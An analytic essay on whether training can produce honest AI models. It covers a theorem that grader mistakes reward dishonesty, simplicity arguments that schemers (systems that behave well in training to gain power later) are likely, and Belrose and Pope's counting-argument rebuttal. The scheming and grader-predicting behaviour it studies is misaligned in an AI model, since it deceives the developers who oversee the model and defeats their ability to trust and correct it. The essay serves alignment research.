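Some grader mistakes make dishonesty the best policy even during training. Suppose the grader believes that cold days are never sunny, but 80% of cold, dry days are sunny. On those days, the system earns a reward for answering "no sun" and none for answering "sun". Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the grader's answer. They prove that if the grader makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that earns the highest possible expected reward is dishonest. Random mistakes, which the system can't predict, need not have this effect.

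The impossibility theorem covers a more favourable case, in which the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some under conditions that training doesn't include. The proof compares a rule that rewards the most probable answer with one that rewards agreeing with the grader. In training, the same answers are best under both rules. A system that follows the second rule everywhere therefore earns full reward in training but repeats the grader's mistakes elsewhere. If the training strategy could produce any system that earns full reward, it could produce this one.

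The conclusion depends heavily on the word "may" in Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The chances need not be equal, so a strategy that produced the honest system 999 times out of 1,000 would still count as indifferent, and the theorem would apply to it. If someone proved that gradient descent always finds the honest system because that system is simpler, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply.

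The paper's abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This broader claim also needs the condition of indifference, because gradient descent may reach one of two systems far more easily than the other even if they behave identically in training. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't give the probability of an honest system, just as the eight functions in the three-bit table didn't give the probability of "the first bit".

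The framework also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every question asks for the value of one variable, and the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables.
- The system is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- For the result on learnable mistakes, the system makes a single decision, its best answer depends on the conditions, and its answer affects nothing except its reward. An assistant whose advice people act on would violate this.

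Dropping the shared variables would probably make honesty harder, since a system might have no concept that matches the question. The claim about behaviour does not cover feedback based on a network's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

### How many bits honesty takes

We can judge which of the two functions is more likely only by comparing them under an inductive bias. A well-known comparison uses description length. In this example, a model watches several days of video from a town and answers questions about what will happen next. It needs a detailed model of the world, including the people in it. To answer honestly, it also needs a translation from its internal description of events into ordinary language. To predict a grader, it only has to locate the grader in its world model and work out what that person would say. The world model already describes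 how the grader uses language, so the model doesn't need a second description of how language works.

Suppose the world model takes a trillion bits, the honest translation takes 10,000, and the instructions for predicting the grader take 1,000.

| Function | Total description length (bits) |
|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 1,000,000,010,000 |
| Predict the grader | 1,000,000,001,000 |

The honest function takes 9,000 more bits to specify than its rival, a relative difference of less than one part in 100 million. A simplicity bias that depended on relative size would barely favour the rival. But if each extra bit halved a function's probability, the honest function would be 2^9000 times less likely. These numbers are invented, so the argument relies only on the claim that the honest function takes more bits.

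The claim that simplicity favours the intended objective is doubtful for a pretrained language model. Its training text includes both accurate reports and mistaken ones, so representing both what is true and what a particular person would say helps the model predict that text. If the model has a usable internal feature for each, selecting either one might take only a few bits, and either could take fewer bits than the other. The feature for "true" might also track what well-informed people would write, in which case selecting it wouldn't help with questions that nobody can answer.

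Description length also doesn't measure the computation needed to produce each answer. A model that predicts the grader's answers has to work out what happens and then what the grader would notice and conclude, while an honest model can skip the second step. This extra computation might matter in a network with a fixed number of layers, though it's hard to say how much.

Some critics doubt that "the honest answer" is well defined. If someone asks about a break-in at a data centre, "nobody entered" could be a fair answer even though an authorised technician did. The usual reply is that, despite such borderline cases, answering honestly is a different function from giving the answer a grader would accept. If an intruder entered and altered the security logs, "nobody entered" is wrong on any reasonable reading, yet a grader who sees only the logs would accept it.

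### Making honesty cheaper

One proposal tries to remove the rival's advantage by making the honest translation useful for something else. The model has two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the grader, and the two share a world model. Developers choose training questions on which the outputs should agree.

The model can instead be described in two stages. The first stage specifies half of the world model and both outputs, which takes 500 billion bits plus 11,000. The second specifies the other half, including how people behave. Since the outputs have to agree on the training questions, the second stage can exclude every description of people who would misuse the language. If only one description in 2^10,000 meets this requirement, it saves 10,000 bits. The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for predicting the grader alone.

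This result depends on random descriptions of people being as unlikely to use language correctly as random translations are, and even then it only produces a tie. A direct implementation would also take a great deal of computation, because it would have to repeatedly estimate during training what share of possible models pass the agreement test.

To break the tie, developers could label the data in two ways, one quick and one careful. The quick labeller might be a person working alone, and the careful one a team with more time and help from AI systems. Training on questions that only the careful labeller gets right would rule out a model that predicts the quick labeller. A model that predicts the careful labeller would still fit the data, but it might take longer to describe than the honest translation. This is like adding photographs of water birds on land to weaken a shortcut. The method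 fails if the careful labeller is also easy to describe.

The labels wouldn't have to be perfect. If a chair in a video is hidden behind a table, a labeller may count one chair too few. If the model has also failed to detect the chair, training on that label doesn't favour copying the labeller over reporting the model's own belief. The harmful mistakes are those the model can detect, much like the learnable mistakes in the impossibility theorem. Developers might therefore use the current model to help find labels to recheck. These ideas were only sketched, without an experiment to test them.

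### A simpler goal than the intended one

The argument about goals concerns schemers, systems that behave well in training because doing so helps them gain power later. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in his report *Scheming AIs*, examines a version that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave in 2022. It treats a system as three parts whose complexities add up:

complexity of the system = complexity of its world model + complexity of its planning procedure + complexity of its goal

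Hubinger assumes that every candidate has the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ only in their goals. A system with the intended goal has to contain that goal, however complicated it is. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning reward now would help it pursue nearly all of them later. A training process biased towards short descriptions can therefore select the schemer with the simplest goal. "Be helpful, harmless and honest" seems long compared with "maximise hydrogen", Carlsmith's placeholder for whatever the simplest goal may be.

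Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's simpler goal can save a large share of a model's parameters. He takes a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, of which the model knows at least 10,000. These concepts then take up at most about a million parameters each, on average. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, it would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's total.

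A scheming model needs the concept of honesty too, because to get high reward from developers who want honest answers, it has to understand what they want. Since the world model already contains the concept whether the model is honest or scheming, the relevant measure of complexity is how many more bits it takes to make that concept a goal.

### The cost of pointing to a concept

If a concept is already in the world model, the goal part only needs a pointer to it. About 20 bits are enough to pick out one of a million stored concepts (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the instruction "pursue concept number n" takes about 20 bits plus a fixed amount for the instruction itself. If all addresses have the same length, this total is the same whether n stands for honesty or hydrogen, even if the concept takes a million parameters to store.

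The schemer regains an advantage if some addresses are shorter than others. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is the 15th concept and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect things, is the 125,355th, so their addresses take 4 and 17 binary digits. He points out that we would need a reason to think concepts that are simple to store are also simple to point to. But the argument works without that assumption if training can turn some concepts into goals more easily than others and a schemer can have whichever goal is easiest to produce.

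Carlsmith estimates the size of this advantage. With 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal that earns full reward has a pointer of roughly average length, and each bit takes up one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small.

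Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work that earns reward. In that case, freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if each extra bit halved the probability, as it does for computer programs written by coin tosses, a 50-bit saving would make the schemer about 10^15 times as likely. We can't tell from the measured bias of small random networks which account is closer to the truth for goals, because the measurements concern output functions on short strings and give only an upper limit on their probability.

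A very strong simplicity bias might lead a system trained to collect gold coins to pursue hydrogen, or whatever else had the shortest pointer, even if that goal had played no part in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and stories about schemers usually involve goals with some connection to training. Training might give shorter pointers to the concepts it uses most, but this would also help the intended goal, which developers try to make prominent in training.

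A strong bias towards simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming. If gradient descent keeps replacing a schemer's goal with a simpler one, good behaviour now won't preserve the original goal.

### What "simple" measures

Carlsmith complains that these discussions often leave "simplicity" vague. Hubinger measures it roughly by the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in an ordinary programming language. Switching to another language could easily erase an advantage of a few dozen bits. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, though he leaves open how to measure this.

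In a third use, "simpler" just means "more probable". Among 1,000 suspects, "the murderer is a man" is more probable beforehand than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and some people would call it simpler for that reason alone. In this sense, the claim that schemers are simple can't explain why they are probable. Similarly, the fact that many different goals lead to scheming doesn't show that any particular schemer has a short algorithm.

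Measuring only the goal's complexity also leaves out the reasoning needed to pursue it. A schemer has to work out that reward will help it later, and when to stop cooperating. A system that directly pursues the intended goal doesn't need to do this. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning might take additional parameters, so a schemer could need a longer algorithm even if its goal is simpler.

The usual defence of a simplicity bias may not extend to goals. Preferring simple functions helps with prediction if many patterns in the world are simple, but as Carlsmith notes, a goal can't turn out to be right or wrong as a prediction can, unless there are moral facts for it to match. Gradient descent might still apply the same bias to both goals and predictions.

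### Counting goals

Another version of the argument for scheming doesn't mention simplicity. Many goals would motivate scheming and few would motivate honest cooperation, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless something prevents it. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always fail on new inputs, because many functions fit any set of training labels and almost all of them are wrong elsewhere.

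In one example, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the 992 answers has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet networks trained on the task generalise. They do so even though networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for errors on held-back examples and found some with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new inputs. These were usually close in weight space to networks that generalised well.

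Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The answer can depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

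| How one picks the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| A random point along a random radius, with the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| A random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

"A random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to pick it, just as "a random chord" of a circle has none until someone specifies how to draw it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* still grants that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people actually train these systems. A commenter replied that intended goals would be rare in almost any space one might choose. The author answered that this claim requires counting the possible spaces, which is open to the same objection.

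Defenders of the argument say we should count weight settings or programs rather than functions. In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender began with programs whose bits are chosen by coin toss. Indifference about each bit makes short programs more probable than long ones, which favours addition over an arbitrary table of answers. One co-author of the essay saw no reason to expect this reasoning about idealised computers to apply to neural networks. In another discussion, Belrose doubted that the simplicity bias of networks has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

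Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. He also pointed to a difference between addition and goals, which seems to be the parody's main weakness. An unrelated function has a 1 in 19,999 chance of matching each addition label, so the 992 labels are about 14,000 bits of evidence against it. A capable schemer gives the rewarded answers whatever its goal is, so the labels are no evidence against any of its possible goals. Networks can therefore generalise well on addition and still have an underdetermined goal.

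Byrnes's reply assumes a system that can already plan and deceive. He accepts that counting goals gives negligible evidence if, for other reasons, scheming isn't a realistic option. The agents in the coin game were far from capable of scheming, which may be part of why a few levels with a moved coin were enough to correct them.

### Putting the premises together

A toy calculation shows how much depends on unmeasured quantities. Suppose the intended goal has a 14-bit pointer, and a million rival goals have 20-bit pointers. Suppose also that every rival goal leads to scheming and earns full reward in training, and that a schemer also needs extra bits for the reasoning that scheming requires. The table compares the combined probability of all the schemers with that of the system with the intended goal.

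| Extra bits for scheming | If each bit halves the probability | If two bits halve the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 15,600 to 1 for the schemers | 125,000 to 1 for the schemers |
| 14 | about even | about 980 to 1 for the schemers |
| 30 | about 69,000 to 1 for the intended goal | about 4 to 1 for the schemers |

If scheming takes no extra bits to specify, the schemers together are much more likely than the system with the intended goal, even though each of them is less likely. If it takes 30 extra bits, the system with the intended goal becomes more likely under the stronger bias, but not under the weaker one. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. Nobody seems to have measured the length of the pointers, the number of extra bits or the strength of the bias for a large model, so an argument from simplicity can favour either the schemers or the intended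 goal.

Belrose and Pope think that evidence from real networks counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer in training. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. These points have some force, but a small change in the text, such as an added "not", can greatly change a model's internal representation. Byrnes agrees that deception takes more computation than honesty and that this is evidence against it, though he thinks the evidence might be very weak.

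Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, an overfitted network could output the same constant for every input outside its training set, which is simpler than continuing the real pattern, so training should prefer it. But this measures the simplicity of only part of the function. In the addition example, the whole function would also have to contain the 992 training answers, which take about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition is short. The parody therefore fails, but it shows that comparing only one part of a system can mislead, and Hubinger does this when he compares only the goals.

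They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. This seems too confident. If the arguments for scheming are as weak as they say, then we lack evidence for it, but we would need evidence against it to justify a probability that low.

### Whether a goal is a separate part

Hubinger's sum and the pointer calculation both assume that a system has a goal one could replace without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption. They argue that a network learns many habits that are triggered by different situations, and that people attribute a goal to it when that is a convenient summary of its behaviour. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that a fully replaceable goal is inefficient, because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is needed for another, and couldn't take shortcuts that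 work for only one goal.

Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, scores each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that a larger N would lead it to plans that exploit errors in the scoring, such as one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than to blackmailing people to prevent lawsuits. This would be disastrous for the patients, but it isn't scheming. It resembles how best-of-N sampling selects answers that a reward model overrates.

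Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that eats flies. Where most small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same food, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one a frog aims at, and he used the problem to object to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that no such precise fact exists, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

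This is a good answer for a frog that lives where its ancestors lived, but it helps less when developers use a system in situations that training didn't cover. If someone throws a black pellet past the frog, the frog either snaps at it or doesn't, whether or not its brain contains anything we could call a goal. So the underdetermination remains even if goals aren't separate parts. But if they aren't, the complexity belongs to the system's behaviour as a whole, which undermines any attempt to add up the bits for a world model, a planner and a goal.

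Real systems may be somewhere in between. Belrose later clarified that the essay wasn't meant to deny that goals describe some AI systems well. After narrow training, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers on unrelated topics, which suggests that a small change can switch some of a pretrained model's broad dispositions. A stronger test would be to change one small part of an agent and see whether the agent then uses all its old skills, including finding new routes and planning ahead, to pursue a different goal. If it did, Hubinger's method of adding up bits would be a reasonable approximation for that agent.
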